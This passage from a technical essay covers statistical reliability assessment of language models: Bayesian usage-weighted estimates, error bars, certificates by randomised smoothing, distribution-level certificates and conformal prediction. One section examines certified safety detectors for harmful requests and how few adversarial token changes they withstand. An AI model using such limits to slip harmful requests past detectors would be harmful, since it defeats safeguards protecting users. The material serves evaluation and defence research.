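All groups in a domain share the same $\mu_i$ and $\nu_i$. The first is the domain's average success rate, and the second describes how tightly the groups cluster around it. Sharing them lets results in one group inform the estimate for another, which statisticians call partial pooling. For given values of $\mu_i$ and $\nu_i$, the expected success rate of a group after testing is

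$$\frac{C_{ij}+\mu_i\nu_i}{N_{ij}+\nu_i}.$$

Suppose the domain average is 0.85 and $\nu_i$ is 20. A group with 6 successes in 10 tasks gets an estimate of 23/30, or 0.77, because the related groups outweigh its own few results. A group with 600 successes in 1,000 tasks gets 0.605, close to its own rate of 0.6.

The assessor knows neither $\mu_i$ nor $\nu_i$, so $\mu_i$ gets a $\mathrm{Beta}(a_i,b_i)$ prior and $\nu_i$ gets a Gamma prior, which covers the positive numbers and has mean $c_i/d_i$. The assessor gives each of the four constants an interval, which makes the priors imprecise. An expert who expects a success rate between 0.8 and 0.9, with confidence worth 30 to 100 observations, would let $a_i$ range from 24 to 90 and $b_i$ from 3 to 20. Every admissible combination of constants yields a posterior, and the outer limits of all these posteriors form an envelope.

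The usage weights then combine the groups into domains and the domains into one figure for the whole model:

$$p_i=\sum_j\Omega_{ij}\theta_{ij},\qquad p_L=\sum_i W_i\,p_i,\qquad R_L(n)=p_L^{\,n}.$$

Here $\Omega_{ij}$ is a group's share of its domain, $W_i$ is the domain's share of all use, and $R_L(n)$ is the probability of completing the next $n$ tasks without a failure. The failure probability per demand is $1-p_L$.

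As with the coin, averaging $p_L^{\,n}$ over the posterior gives a higher result when the success rate is less certain. A model known to succeed 80% of the time has an 11% chance of ten successes in a row. If its rate is equally likely to be 70% or 90%, the chance rises to 19%, although the assessor knows less. A cautious assessor would therefore use a lower bound instead of the average.

HIP-LLM also assumes that domains are independent, so poor results in coding do not change the estimate for law. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues argue that coding and law draw on largely separate skills and training data. Independence is harder to accept for coding and reasoning, the pair they test, because a model that follows instructions carelessly will probably do worse at both. Their remedy is to place related domains as groups under a common parent, which keeps the mathematics unchanged.

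### Four tests and four models

The experiments used two sets of programming problems and two reading tests. MBPP contains basic Python tasks, and DS-1000 contains data-science tasks in Python. BoolQ has yes-or-no questions about short passages, and RACE-H has multiple-choice questions at high-school level. Each task ran in a fresh session. Two of the models were from OpenAI and two from Anthropic, all since superseded.

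| Test | Assumed share of use | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Haiku 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP | 3% | 0.440 | 0.471 | 0.450 | 0.447 |
| DS-1000 | 12% | 0.490 | 0.420 | 0.493 | 0.483 |
| BoolQ | 41% | 0.890 | 0.909 | 0.900 | 0.883 |
| RACE-H | 44% | 0.820 | 0.552 | 0.840 | 0.859 |
| Weighted average | 100% | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.81 | 0.81 |

The shares of use are simply the relative sizes of the datasets. They imply that 85% of what people ask is a reading test, because the reading collections are larger. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues state plainly that the sizes are a stand-in to show how the method works and that nobody should use them for a real deployment. The last row is therefore a worked example, and it measures nobody's actual experience of these models. (Real data on what people ask do exist, with problems of their own.)

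The experiment that varies the weights is more informative. When BoolQ makes up 90% of reading tasks and RACE-H 10%, GPT-4o's expected success rate is 0.9 × 0.909 + 0.1 × 0.552, or about 0.87. With the shares reversed, it is about 0.59. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate falls only from about 0.89 to 0.85, because its two scores are close together. The same change lowers GPT-4o's chance of succeeding on ten tasks in a row from 26% to 0.5%, and Sonnet's from 33% to 19%. The usage profile therefore matters more when a model's scores differ more between task groups, which an assessor can check before knowing anything about how the model will be used.

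The scores are less certain than the arithmetic. The paper's text ranks Haiku 3.5 lowest on RACE-H, followed by GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o and Sonnet 4.5, but the table ranks Haiku 3.5 highest and GPT-4o far below the other three. The text also gives all four models an expected success rate of 0.80 to 0.87 on a single task, which is impossible for GPT-4o given the scores and weights above. The accepted manuscript of the journal article, dated March 2026, still contains both conflicts. It also reports an MBPP score of 0.471 for Sonnet 4.5 in a separate experiment, the same score the table lists for GPT-4o. Some results may therefore be listed under the wrong model's name. If so, the model whose result depends so strongly on the profile might not be GPT-4o, though the calculation would still apply to whichever model it is.

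The priors had little effect in these experiments. The intervals for $c_i$ and $d_i$ ran from 1 to 25, so the expected pooling strength was at most 25 imaginary observations, compared with 257 real ones in MBPP, the smallest set. At that strength, pooling moves a group's estimate less than a tenth of the way towards the domain average. The experiments had two groups per domain. Partial pooling would matter more for an assessor with hundreds of small groups, which is more realistic for a general-purpose assistant.

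The computed envelope may also be too narrow. The software tried 160 combinations of the constants in each domain and at most 512 of the 25,600 possible pairings across the two domains, so it could miss the extremes. The calculation takes little computation, far less than visiting image cells one at a time, and needed only 314 megabytes of memory with 40 groups per domain. Most of the work is in running and scoring the tasks.

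### A simulation with a known answer

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues tested HIP-LLM on a simulated system with four task groups and a known overall success rate of 0.5860. They compared it with three other Bayesian estimators under three usage profiles: the true one, a version of it with errors of up to 20% in each weight, and one based on dataset sizes. They ran every comparison with 1,900 simulated tasks and again with 19,000.

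The true profile gave the smallest errors for every method in the smaller sample, as one would hope, but for no method in the larger sample.

| Error in the larger sample | Profile from dataset sizes | Approximate profile | True profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent groups, uninformative prior | 0.0047 | 0.0027 | 0.0068 |
| Independent groups, informative prior | 0.0048 | 0.0025 | 0.0066 |
| HiBayES | 0.0049 | 0.0027 | 0.0069 |
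| HIP-LLM | 0.0000–0.0006 | 0.0096–0.0108 | 0.0063–0.0076 |

Chance is enough to explain the first three rows. The simulation apparently drew one set of results for each sample size, and with the true profile the only error is sampling error from that draw. The wrong profiles happened to imply an overall rate close to the right one, so their error could offset the sampling error. A fair test would repeat the draw many times and include a profile that implies a clearly different overall rate.

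In the HIP-LLM row, the posterior medians under the true profile run from 0.5784 to 0.5797, but the 90% interval starts at 0.5832. Chance cannot explain this, because a distribution's median always lies inside its own central 90% interval. The same mismatch appears under the approximate profile. The medians and intervals probably come from different runs, so the near-zero error in the first column is not evidence that the method is more accurate.

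The smaller sample shows the envelope's effect more clearly. Under the true profile, HIP-LLM's 90% interval ran from 0.5446 to 0.6100, about 14% wider than the simplest method's. That is a modest increase in exchange for not having to defend a single prior. The bottom of the interval is a safer worst-case estimate than the lowest median, 0.5738, which Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues suggest using. The median is a poor choice because, even under the most pessimistic prior, the true rate is as likely as not to be lower.

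### Simpler error bars

An assessor can test task groups without adopting all of this. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a sample from a larger population and attaches an ordinary confidence interval to the score. For a success rate $\hat p$ on $N$ independent questions, the 95% interval is roughly

$$\hat p\pm1.96\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/N}.$$

With MBPP's 257 tasks and a score near 0.45, the margin of error is 6 percentage points on either side. The four models' scores span only 3 points, too little to rank them. Miller also recommends comparing two models question by question, which removes variation caused by differences in question difficulty. For related questions, such as several about one passage, Miller uses clustered standard errors, which widen the interval.

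Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) introduced partial pooling to this field with *HiBayES*, a framework from the UK AI Security Institute. It fits hierarchical Bayesian models to evaluation results, with tasks nested in groups and groups in domains. HIP-LLM builds on this structure by adding explicit usage weights, sets of priors and predictions about runs of future tasks.

| | Miller | HiBayES | HIP-LLM |
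|---|---|---|---|
| Related tasks or groups | Clustered standard errors | Partial pooling | Partial pooling |
| Prior beliefs | None | One uninformative prior | A set of informative priors |
| Usage profile | Whatever the test set implies | Whatever the test set implies | Explicit weights |
| Result | Confidence interval | One posterior | Envelope of posteriors |

Usage weights are the addition that matters most for reliability, and they can be used without the others. Given independent samples from each group, an assessor could multiply Miller's standard error for each group by the group's weight, add the squares, and take the square root. This would give a confidence interval for the usage-weighted rate without any priors.

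Whether the hierarchy is worth its extra assumptions depends on the data. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation*, a follow-up to HiBayES, found that methods which ignored the hierarchy gave biased estimates and could produce spurious differences between models. On a benchmark for AI agents, the hierarchical models' estimates of how much reasoning helped were four times less sensitive to changes in the available data than estimates from resampling whole clusters of results. NIST, the US standards agency, compared a closely related kind of model with simpler calculations in its report AI 800-3. When the model suited the data, it gave similar accuracy estimates and measured uncertainty more efficiently, but it required more assumptions about the benchmark.

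Practitioners have not settled on Bayesian or non-Bayesian statistics either. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), which describes a software package for small evaluation samples, adopts non-Bayesian methods but acknowledges that one of its own recommendations favours Bayesian ones. It treats reporting no uncertainty, which is common, as a far greater risk than choosing the wrong school of statistics.

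### Choosing which tasks to score

All these methods take the test results as given. When a person has to score the results, the assessor must also choose which tasks to score. Asgari, Guerriero and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Probabilistic Operational Testing for Large Language Models Evaluation*, compared seven ways of choosing. They tested DistilBERT, a small language model that labels reviews as positive or negative, using three review collections with known labels in place of operational data. They repeated each experiment 30 times, with limits from 50 to 800 labels.

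Plain random sampling is equally likely to pick any review. Most of the alternatives favour reviews on which the model seems unsure, judged by its confidence in the chosen label or by the entropy of its predictions, which measures how evenly the probability is spread over the labels. Because these methods oversample such reviews, the estimate has to give each one less weight, as with the muddled billing messages.

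With 200 labels, random sampling found about 16 to 23 failures, depending on the collection, while a method that sampled reviews with unequal probability found 68 to 85. But random sampling was consistently among the best methods for estimating accuracy. A method that divided the reviews into strata gave the least accurate estimates, although it found at least 70 failures each time. A developer who wants failures to repair and an assessor who wants a failure rate should therefore sample differently, or at least not expect one small sample to serve both equally well.

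How the preference is calculated also matters. On SST-2, a collection of reviews with two labels, one method found 13 failures when it used confidence and 50 when it used entropy. With only two labels, confidence and entropy always rank the reviews in the same order of doubt, so the difference must come from how the method turned these scores into selection probabilities.

DistilBERT is a two-label classifier, despite what the study's title suggests. A model that writes free text has no single confidence score for its answer, so an assessor would need another signal of likely failure. Random sampling within each task group needs no such signal, and this evidence suggests it loses little accuracy.

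### When one task affects the next

Raising a success rate to the power $n$ assumes that the tasks are independent. HIP-LLM defines them as independent because it covers only use in which every task starts a fresh session, though a task can contain several related prompts. Many people instead carry on one long conversation, where an early mistake stays in the context and can affect later answers.

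Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues tried to check how much this matters. They ran 300 BoolQ questions in a single session, during which the retained text grew to about 201 kilobytes. To represent the effect of memory, they then replaced BoolQ's success rate of 0.915 with 0.940 and 0.945 and recalculated the envelopes. The envelopes moved smoothly towards higher reliability, and they concluded that their results are stable.

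The test raises BoolQ's average failure rate but keeps tasks independent, so it doesn't model the clustering of failures that dependence implies. The shift was also bound to be small, because BoolQ has 41% of the weight and raising its rate by 0.03 raises the total by only about 0.012.

Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues represent clustering directly, through the hidden condition of each session. Their hidden Markov model allows several such conditions, or states, and the chance of moving to another state depends only on the current one. If $\bar\theta_s$ is the average success rate in state $s$ and $A_{ss'}$ is the chance of moving from $s$ to $s'$, the probability of $n$ successes in a row from state $s$ is

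$$R_s(n)=\bar\theta_s\sum_{s'}A_{ss'}R_{s'}(n-1),\qquad R_s(1)=\bar\theta_s .$$

A simplified example with invented numbers shows the effect of clustered failures. Suppose that the task success rate is 95% in 90% of sessions and 45% in the rest, which averages to 90%. If tasks were independent at that average rate, the chance of ten successes in a row would be 35%. Here it is 54%, because failures are concentrated in the weaker sessions. Assuming independence can therefore understate the chance of a session without failures. It also makes the assessor overconfident when estimating the success rate from a few long sessions, because the tasks in them provide less evidence than the same number of independent tasks.

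In the experiments, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2 worked through each domain in one continuous conversation. The analysis of Claude's reading tests used three states, with success rates of 0.950, 0.660 and 0.162. Each state tended to last for several tasks, and based on the fitted figures, a stay in the worst state would average about 16.

This looks like strong evidence of dependence, but the paper's own checks weaken it:

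- Three states predicted the later results of Claude's reading session hardly better than one did. The improvement in the predictive score was 0.3%, against 2.8% on simulated data with real dependence. For Claude's coding session and GPT-5.2's reading session, one state did best, which amounts to independence.
- Shuffling the order of Claude's reading results, which should destroy any dependence, did not narrow the interval. Its width went from 0.218 to 0.228.
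- On simulated data with no dependence, the three-state model still gave an interval nearly six times as wide as the independent model's, and a larger error.

This model's extra states widen its intervals even when failures don't cluster, so wide intervals are weak evidence of clustering. When the simulated failures did cluster, the model recovered the true rate much better than the alternatives, so it may be useful on records of real conversations. Those records would also include users changing what they ask after a bad answer, which neither method covers.

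### One average for unlike requests

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues also tried counting a task as a success if any of three attempts passes (Pass@3), rather than only if the first does (Pass@1). This raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's success rate on MBPP from 0.471 to 0.494. They conclude that the estimate is only moderately sensitive to the definition of success, but they tested one model on one benchmark.

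The small rise also suggests that pass rates vary widely within the group. Out of 257 tasks, 121 passed at the first attempt and only 6 more passed with two further tries. If every task had the same 47% chance at every attempt, about 219 would have passed at least once. Sonnet evidently solves some tasks nearly every time and others almost never, so the group's rate of 0.47, though correct as an average, is wrong for almost every individual task. For problems this basic, some of the repeated failures may come from the test set-up, such as a function name that the tests did not expect.

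Repeating each task and keeping the results separate would expose this. *Don't Pass@k* (2025) proposes a Bayesian method that models each question's outcomes separately, allows graded scores as well as pass or fail, and adds attempts until the intervals are narrow enough. On competition mathematics, it ranked models more stably than Pass@k with far fewer samples. This helps measure performance on questions already chosen for the test, but users will mostly ask different ones.

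The average hides differences between people for the same reason. A programmer whose tasks are all ones that Sonnet can solve would see almost no failures, while a colleague in the same task group might see almost only failures. Neither could learn this from the group's rate, however narrow its interval. They also could not learn whether rewording a request would change the result, because these tests give each task in only one wording and leave out the realisation distribution.

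With smaller groups, each group's average would better represent an individual request, but each group would need its own scored tasks. At MBPP's margin of 6 points, 1,000 separate groups would require about 257,000 scored tasks. Partial pooling can reduce that number only to the extent that the groups are similar.

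## Third view: keep local guarantees, around a prompt or over a stated set of prompts

The first two views depend on knowing how often people make each kind of request. Researchers who verify neural networks have traditionally worked without that knowledge. They prove or bound how a model behaves near one input or over a specified set of inputs. The result, called a certificate, does not cover other inputs.

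A local certificate can be useful even if it doesn't give a global failure rate. It doesn't depend on the operational profile, so it stays true when users change their habits. It also covers inputs chosen to cause a failure. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) point out in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* that a worst-case certificate rules out every successful attack of the kind it covers. Certificates can also be useful for rare but important requests. A hospital may want a guarantee about how an assistant responds to a description of chest pain, even if only one patient in ten thousand types one.

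An assessor who wants a failure probability also needs to know whether certificates could supply the error rates that go with the usage weights.

### Why exact proofs stop at small networks

For a small classifier, a verifier can check a whole region of inputs at once. The usual technique, bound propagation, starts with the range of each input value and computes, layer by layer, the range of every later value. If the lowest possible score for the correct label is above the highest possible score for any other label, the classifier labels every input in the region correctly.

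These ranges are safe but usually too wide, because the calculation doesn't fully account for how quantities depend on one another. Suppose $x$ lies between 0 and 1. The difference $x-x$ is always 0, but calculating it from the two ranges alone gives a range from −1 to 1. Better methods account for some dependencies, but the excess width still grows with depth. The problem is worse in transformers, the networks behind most language models, because their attention layers multiply uncertain quantities by one another. In a large model the final ranges can become so wide that they rule nothing out.

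Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Lumos*, also identify two practical obstacles. This kind of verification needs the model's parameters, which companies keep secret for their leading models, and every new architecture would need its own verifier. Earlier work on language mostly proved simple properties, such as that the answer stays the same when words are swapped for others on a fixed list.

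Exact methods can still help with a single prompt. Beaver, a verifier that Chaudhary and colleagues use within Lumos, gives a guarantee over all the answers a model might generate for one prompt. That would bound the last factor in Zhao's formula, the probability of failure on one concrete input, but the sums over wordings and demands would remain.

### Randomised smoothing, step by step

Randomised smoothing avoids looking inside the network. The verifier builds a new classifier that takes a vote over randomly altered copies of the input, then proves something about the vote. For a text of $n$ words, the procedure is:

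1. Keep $s$ words chosen at random and mask the others.
2. Fill the gaps or leave them empty, and have the model classify the result.
3. Repeat this many times and take the most common label, $c$.
4. From the counts, compute a lower confidence bound on $p_c$, the probability that a randomly altered copy gets the label $c$.
5. Calculate how many changed words the vote is certain to survive.

The last step relies on a simple observation. Suppose somebody changes $d$ words of the text. Whenever the mask hides all $d$ of them, the original and the changed text produce the same masked copy, so the model gives both the same label. In every other case the verifier assumes the worst. The probability $p_c$ can therefore fall by at most the chance that at least one changed word stays visible:

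$$\Delta_d = 1-\binom{n-d}{s}\Big/\binom{n}{s}.$$

With two labels, the vote is safe as long as $p_c-\Delta_d$ is above one half.

For a ten-word film review with three words visible each time, $\Delta_1$ is 1 − 84/120, or 0.30, for one changed word, and $\Delta_2$ is 1 − 56/120, or 0.53, for two. If 90% of the altered copies come out as positive, the vote stays positive after any one-word change, since 0.90 − 0.30 = 0.60. It may not stay positive after two, since 0.90 − 0.53 = 0.37. Masking more words would reduce $\Delta_d$, but it would give the model less to read and so lower $p_c$.

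The guarantee applies to the vote, not to the original model, so a company that wants it has to classify many altered copies of every request. *Quantitative Certification of Bias in Large Language Models* (2024) dismisses smoothed language models as impractical because running them takes orders of magnitude more computation.

### CluCERT and what its certificates cover

In *CluCERT*, Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026) try to reduce the computation smoothing needs and enlarge its bounds. A language model first ranks the words of the input by importance and drops the less important ones. A program then masks words at random and replaces them with synonyms, which it finds in the lexical database WordNet and among words with similar embeddings. It embeds each altered copy, clusters the copies and keeps only the largest cluster, on the theory that copies that preserve the meaning lie close together.

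Wang and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 on film reviews (SST-2), news articles in four categories (AG News) and school mathematics problems (GSM8K). They took 2,000 examples from each collection and made 1,000 altered copies of each. The table gives the average number of changed words that the certificates covered, at 95% confidence.

| Method | SST-2 | AG News | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| RanMASK, which leaves the gaps empty | 1.24 | 2.78 | 0.80 |
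| SelfDenoise, in which a language model fills the gaps | 1.38 | 3.08 | 0.92 |
| CluCERT without clustering | 1.51 | 3.38 | 1.05 |
| CluCERT | 1.58 | 3.51 | 1.16 |

CluCERT was also about 6.8 times as fast as SelfDenoise, mainly because looking up a synonym is much quicker than asking a language model for one. But its certificates are small and vary a lot between examples. On SST-2 and GSM8K, the standard deviation of certificate size is at least as large as the average, so many examples probably got no guarantee against even one changed word.

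These numbers also may not be guarantees. The proof requires the two masked texts to become identical once the mask hides every changed word. This holds if the program fills the gaps from the visible words alone, as a language model can. But a synonym finder has to look at the hidden word. If somebody changes "thoughtful" to "polite" and the mask hides that position, the program looks up synonyms of two different words, and the texts can differ.

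A second gap concerns $\gamma$, a factor between 0 and 1 by which Wang and colleagues multiply $\Delta_d$ because a visible changed word doesn't always change the model's answer. They can't calculate $\gamma$, so they substitute $p_c$, which assumes that the model is equally likely to choose the label $c$ whether or not it can see the words an adversary would change. In the ten-word example, suppose $p_c$ is 0.75. Without the factor, one changed word could bring it down to 0.45, so there is no certificate. With $\gamma=0.75$, the limit becomes 0.75 − 0.75 × 0.30, or 0.525, and there is a certificate. But the assumption is least plausible for the words that matter most. An adversary would change a word like "dreadful" because seeing it helps the model recognise a bad review.

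The other two additions also cause problems. The proof concerns the vote over all copies, but clustering discards some copies after the program has drawn them, and a changed text may have a different largest cluster. The certificate counts changes to the shortened text, not to the user's full message. Changing one word in the full message could make the ranking keep different words, which would change the shortened text in several places.

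### A sounder proof, and its price

Chen and colleagues keep closer to the mathematics. They certify safety detectors, which are language models prompted to label a request as safe or unsafe. Each token (a word or part of a word) is masked independently with probability $\beta$, and a separate model repairs the text before the detector reads it. If the detector flags a fraction $p_A$ of the noisy copies of a harmful request, then after any $d$ token substitutions it still flags at least

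$$p_{\mathrm{adv}}\ \ge\ p_A-(1-\beta^d).$$

The reasoning is the same as before, since $\beta^d$ is the chance that the mask hides all $d$ changed tokens. Chen and colleagues also show that no larger certificate is possible from $p_A$ alone. A larger one would need extra information about the model, such as a limit on how sharply its output can change.

The bound weakens quickly as more tokens change. Chen and colleagues used $\beta=0.1$ in their main experiments, so after two changed tokens, even a detector that flagged every noisy copy of the original prompt is guaranteed to flag only 1% of the noisy copies of the changed prompt. A majority vote would certify nothing. The smoothed detector therefore raises the alarm if the underlying detector flags more than 0.0046% of noisy copies, or about one in 22,000. When Chen and colleagues raised this threshold to 10%, the average certificate fell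 to zero tokens. They chose the low threshold by testing harmless prompts, and they acknowledge that this doesn't show how often the detector would raise false alarms on other harmless prompts.

On 50 harmful requests, the average certificate covered about 2 tokens for a detector based on GPT-4o and about 1 token for one based on the much smaller Vicuna-7B. Replacing tokens at random gave similar results to masking them.

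Each configuration required a million noisy copies of each of the 50 requests. All the configurations together took about two weeks on eight H800 GPUs, or roughly 2,700 GPU-hours. Much of that computation may have been unnecessary, because the average certificates were unchanged when Chen and colleagues recalculated the bounds as if they had drawn 100,000 copies per request. With 10,000 copies, the average for masking fell only from 1.64 to 1.39 tokens. The computation needed to use the detector is harder to reduce, because an operator would need tens of thousands of noisy copies of every incoming request to tell whether the flagged share is above or below one in 22,000.

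More computing power would not extend the certificates far, because changing a few words can change a text's correct label. Chen and colleagues judged how many tokens somebody would have to remove from each of the 50 requests before its harmful meaning disappeared. The average was about three, which leaves room for 2.12 changes. In the terms of the cell-based method, differently labelled texts are only about three tokens apart.

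One of their detectors, based on Llama-3-8B with GPT-4o repairing the masked text, went past that limit, with an average certificate of 2.76 tokens. It would presumably keep flagging some requests that had become harmless. A smoothing certificate guarantees that the answer stays the same, which is useful only where the correct answer also stays the same. The mathematics problems in GSM8K are the clearest example, because a one-word certificate there covers replacing "five" with "six", which usually makes the old answer wrong.

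### From labels to generated text

Smoothing requires the model to output labels, because it works by majority vote. If a model writes a paragraph in response to each altered copy of the prompt, almost every paragraph will be different and none will have a majority.

Certifying the answer token by token doesn't solve this. In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, Ghitu and Wicker (2026) explain that a language model generates each token based on the ones before it. A certificate for the tenth token that is computed with the first nine fixed no longer holds if any of those nine changes. A verifier also can't treat each complete answer as a label, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{470}$ answers of 100 tokens.

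How much two answers differ in wording is also a poor measure of how much they differ in meaning. An answer that begins "To clean the surface" can give the same advice as one that begins "You should clean the surface", while a change from 2.3 to 2.2 grams can ruin an experiment. Ghitu and Wicker therefore distinguish stability, where no token changes, from validity, where the answer stays outside a stated set of harmful answers.

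Their own certificates cover changes to the training data, not to the prompt. They train separate models on separate parts of the data, let the models vote on each token, and count how many training examples someone would have to change to alter the result. For a model trained on human preferences, they report stability over eight tokens, about half a sentence. Validity is more useful to an assessor because it reduces a whole answer to pass or fail.

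Once an oracle has made that reduction, smoothing can in principle bound the probability of a pass. Chen and colleagues describe this option but certify detectors instead, because the bound is so weak. The alternatives below give up the worst-case guarantee and estimate how often the model passes.

### Certificates over a stated distribution of prompts

Chaudhary, Singh and their co-authors assume that a language model will fail on some prompts in any large set. A certificate that allowed no failures would therefore always be refused, so theirs bounds the probability that the model's answer to a random prompt passes. The assessor writes a program that generates random prompts, draws $n$ prompts from it independently, runs the model on them and has an oracle judge the answers. The Clopper–Pearson method, an exact calculation for counts of successes and failures, then gives a confidence interval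 for that probability. If 90 of 100 answers pass, the 95% interval runs from about 82% to 95%.

Statistically, this is the same as testing a task group, except that a program defines the population. The result applies to every prompt the program could produce, weighted by how often it would produce it. Newly generated prompts are also less likely than published benchmark questions to have appeared in the model's training data.

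Chaudhary, Jain and Singh (2026), in *Certifying Reading Comprehension in Large Language Models*, generate questions from knowledge graphs, which store facts as links between things. One graph covers medicine and the other is based on Wikipedia. A program picks a random route through the graph and asks the model what lies at the end, so the graph supplies the correct answer. The earlier version, *Certifying Knowledge Comprehension in LLMs* (2024), describes the prompt, which includes passages about the things along the route in shuffled order and may add a misleading passage about something nearby. Larger models did better, and the noise consistently lowered performance.

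*Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs* (Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues, 2025) takes a set of prompts that differ only in the demographic group mentioned, puts the same random text in front of each, and uses a bias detector to compare the answers. The certificate bounds the probability that the detector finds no bias, for that set of prompts and that distribution of opening text. Larger models were not consistently fairer. Such a certificate would be awkward to include in a failure probability per demand, because detecting this bias requires comparing answers to several prompts, and a user normally sends only one of them.

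In Lumos, Chaudhary and colleagues turn the approach into a small programming language. The user describes a scenario as a graph, the program samples pieces of it, and templates turn them into prompts. Others can more easily inspect what a certificate covers, and the language ensures that the samples are independent, which the interval requires. The language also supports multi-turn conversations and images.

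Their driving example concerns Qwen-VL, an older model that takes images and text. For right turns in the rain, its certified probability of a safe response was at most 10%. Separate tools generate the images from the sampled scenarios, so the figure applies to those images and may not hold for pictures from a car's camera. Another certificate combines sampled prompts with Beaver's exact treatment of the answers to each one. With 95% confidence, the 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen-3 had at least a 24% chance of revealing private email information on prompts designed to elicit it.

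These certificates can enter a usage-weighted sum more easily than smoothing certificates can, because they are already failure rates. The difficulty is that the programmer chose the distribution. Let $S(x)$ be the probability that the program generates the prompt $x$, and let $K(x)$ be its probability among users with the same kind of task. If $K(x)$ is never more than $c$ times $S(x)$, then

$$\text{failure rate among users}\ \le\ c\times\text{failure rate in the certificate}.$$

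Suppose a program generates rain in a quarter of its driving scenes, but it rains in half of a company's journeys. If the scenes are otherwise alike, $c$ is 2, and a certified failure rate of at most 1% becomes at most 2%. If users send even one kind of prompt that the program never generates, no finite $c$ exists. The assessor then has to estimate from records of use how common such prompts are.

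### Image generators

A text-to-image model does not output a label that can be compared, and it usually produces a different image each time, even from the same prompt. ProTIP (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, including Zhao, 2024) estimates the probability that a small random change to the prompt alters the model's output. It decides whether a changed prompt counts as a failure by comparing the distribution of images from that prompt with the distribution from the original. Generating images is slow, so the test stops as soon as the evidence is clear either way.

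The result is a local probabilistic robustness figure for one prompt. It could serve as the inner sum in Zhao's formula if the random changes matched the variations that people type. But ProTIP measures only whether the images stay similar, so a model that draws the same wrong picture every time gets a perfect score.

### Conformal prediction

The methods so far measure how often a given system fails. With conformal prediction, the user instead chooses an acceptable error rate, and the method adjusts what the system returns to meet that rate.

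A simplified version for generated text uses 99 past prompts. For each one, a tester counts how many answers the model must generate to get an acceptable one. The tester then puts the 99 counts in order and finds that the 90th is 6. If the next prompt comes from the same source as the others, its count is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the order, so it has at least a 90% chance of falling within the first 90. A system that generates six answers to every new prompt will therefore include an acceptable one at least 90% of the time.

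*Conformal Language Modeling* (Quach, Fisch and colleagues, 2023) refines this idea so that easy prompts need fewer answers. The system generates one answer at a time and rejects any whose estimated quality is too low or that is too similar to one already in the set. It stops once a confidence score for the whole set is high enough. All three thresholds come from calibration prompts for which an admission function, another name for the oracle, can determine which answers are acceptable. The method tests many combinations of thresholds and keeps those for which a test on the calibration data rejects the hypothesis that the error rate is too high, after correcting for the number of combinations tested.

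Write $\mathcal{C}(X)$ for the set of answers to a new prompt $X$. The guarantee is

$$\Pr\Big(\Pr\big(\mathcal{C}(X)\text{ contains an acceptable answer}\mid\text{calibration data}\big)\ge 1-\epsilon\Big)\ge 1-\delta .$$

With $\epsilon=0.1$ and $\delta=0.05$, the calibration data have at least a 95% chance of producing thresholds that work for at least 90% of future prompts. If no combination passes the tests, the system has to decline the task or return something trivial.

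Quach and colleagues applied the method to question answering, summarization and X-ray reports. A radiology report can contain several findings, only some of them right, so they also select individual statements that are likely to be correct. A doctor may find these more helpful than a set of complete reports, at least one of which is probably acceptable.

Like a task group's success rate, the guarantee is an average, so it can hide a minority of prompts on which the system always fails. It also requires new prompts to come from the same distribution as the calibration prompts, whereas a smoothing certificate holds within its small neighbourhood even if the distribution of prompts changes.

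Conformal prediction fits into the reliability calculation almost without change. If the calibration prompts are a fair sample of use, the error rate $\epsilon$ is an upper bound on the failure probability per demand. If the assessor calibrates each task group separately, the weighted average of the groups' error rates gives a bound for the whole. But "failure" here means that the set of answers contains no acceptable one, so even when the method succeeds, a person still has to find an acceptable answer in the set, and an assistant acting on a user's behalf has to choose one itself.

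### Adding local guarantees together

Suppose an assessor has certificates for some task groups, each of which gives an upper bound $U_g$ on the failure rate among users. Let $w_0$ be the share of use that no certificate covers. Without further evidence, the assessor has to allow for failure on all of it:

$$\lambda\ \le\ \sum_g w_g\,U_g+w_0 .$$

For $m$ certificates to hold together with 95% confidence, it is enough to calculate each one at a confidence of $1-0.05/m$.

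Suppose a program generates realistic late-fee and duplicate-charge disputes for Zhao's billing assistant. These make up 60% and 30% of use, and their certified failure rates are at most 1% and 3%. The remaining 10% are disputes about cancelled accounts, for which nobody has written a generator, so the bound has to count them all as failures. The total is 0.6% + 0.9% + 10%, or 11.5%, most of it from the uncertified part. To get below the 2.5% limit in Zhao's example, certificates would have to cover more than 97.5% of use. A company might manage that for a billing service, but for a general-purpose assistant, somebody would have to write generators for nearly everything that people ask.

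Smoothing certificates cover far less. Suppose the assessor has shown that the smoothed system answers one wording of a demand correctly, and that the same answer stays correct for any wording within two word substitutions. If 10% of users phrase the demand within that distance, the certificate shows only that the failure rate for the demand is at most 90%. Most people's messages differ from one another by much more than two words, and usually in length. The certificates of Chen and colleagues don't cover inserted or deleted words, so "Refund?" and "Refund please?" need separate certificates.

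## Fourth view: test-based failure probabilities cannot carry strong claims for open-ended models

An assessor could follow any of the first three views carefully and still be unable to run enough tests. Engineers of life-critical software faced this problem decades before language models existed, and some concluded that testing alone cannot support the strongest claims. Their argument holds even if the system passes every test.

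### How many tests a claim needs

Suppose a system fails on a fraction $p$ of demands, and the assessor draws test tasks independently from the operational profile. The chance that the system passes $n$ tests in a row is $(1-p)^n$. Once that chance falls to 5%, an unbroken run of passes rules out a failure probability of $p$ or more at 95% confidence. Solving $(1-p)^n=0.05$ gives

$$n=\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}\approx\frac{3}{p}.$$

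| Claimed limit on the failure probability | Failure-free tests needed | Daily failures at that limit, with a billion requests a day |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 119 | 25 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 1 million |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 10,000 |
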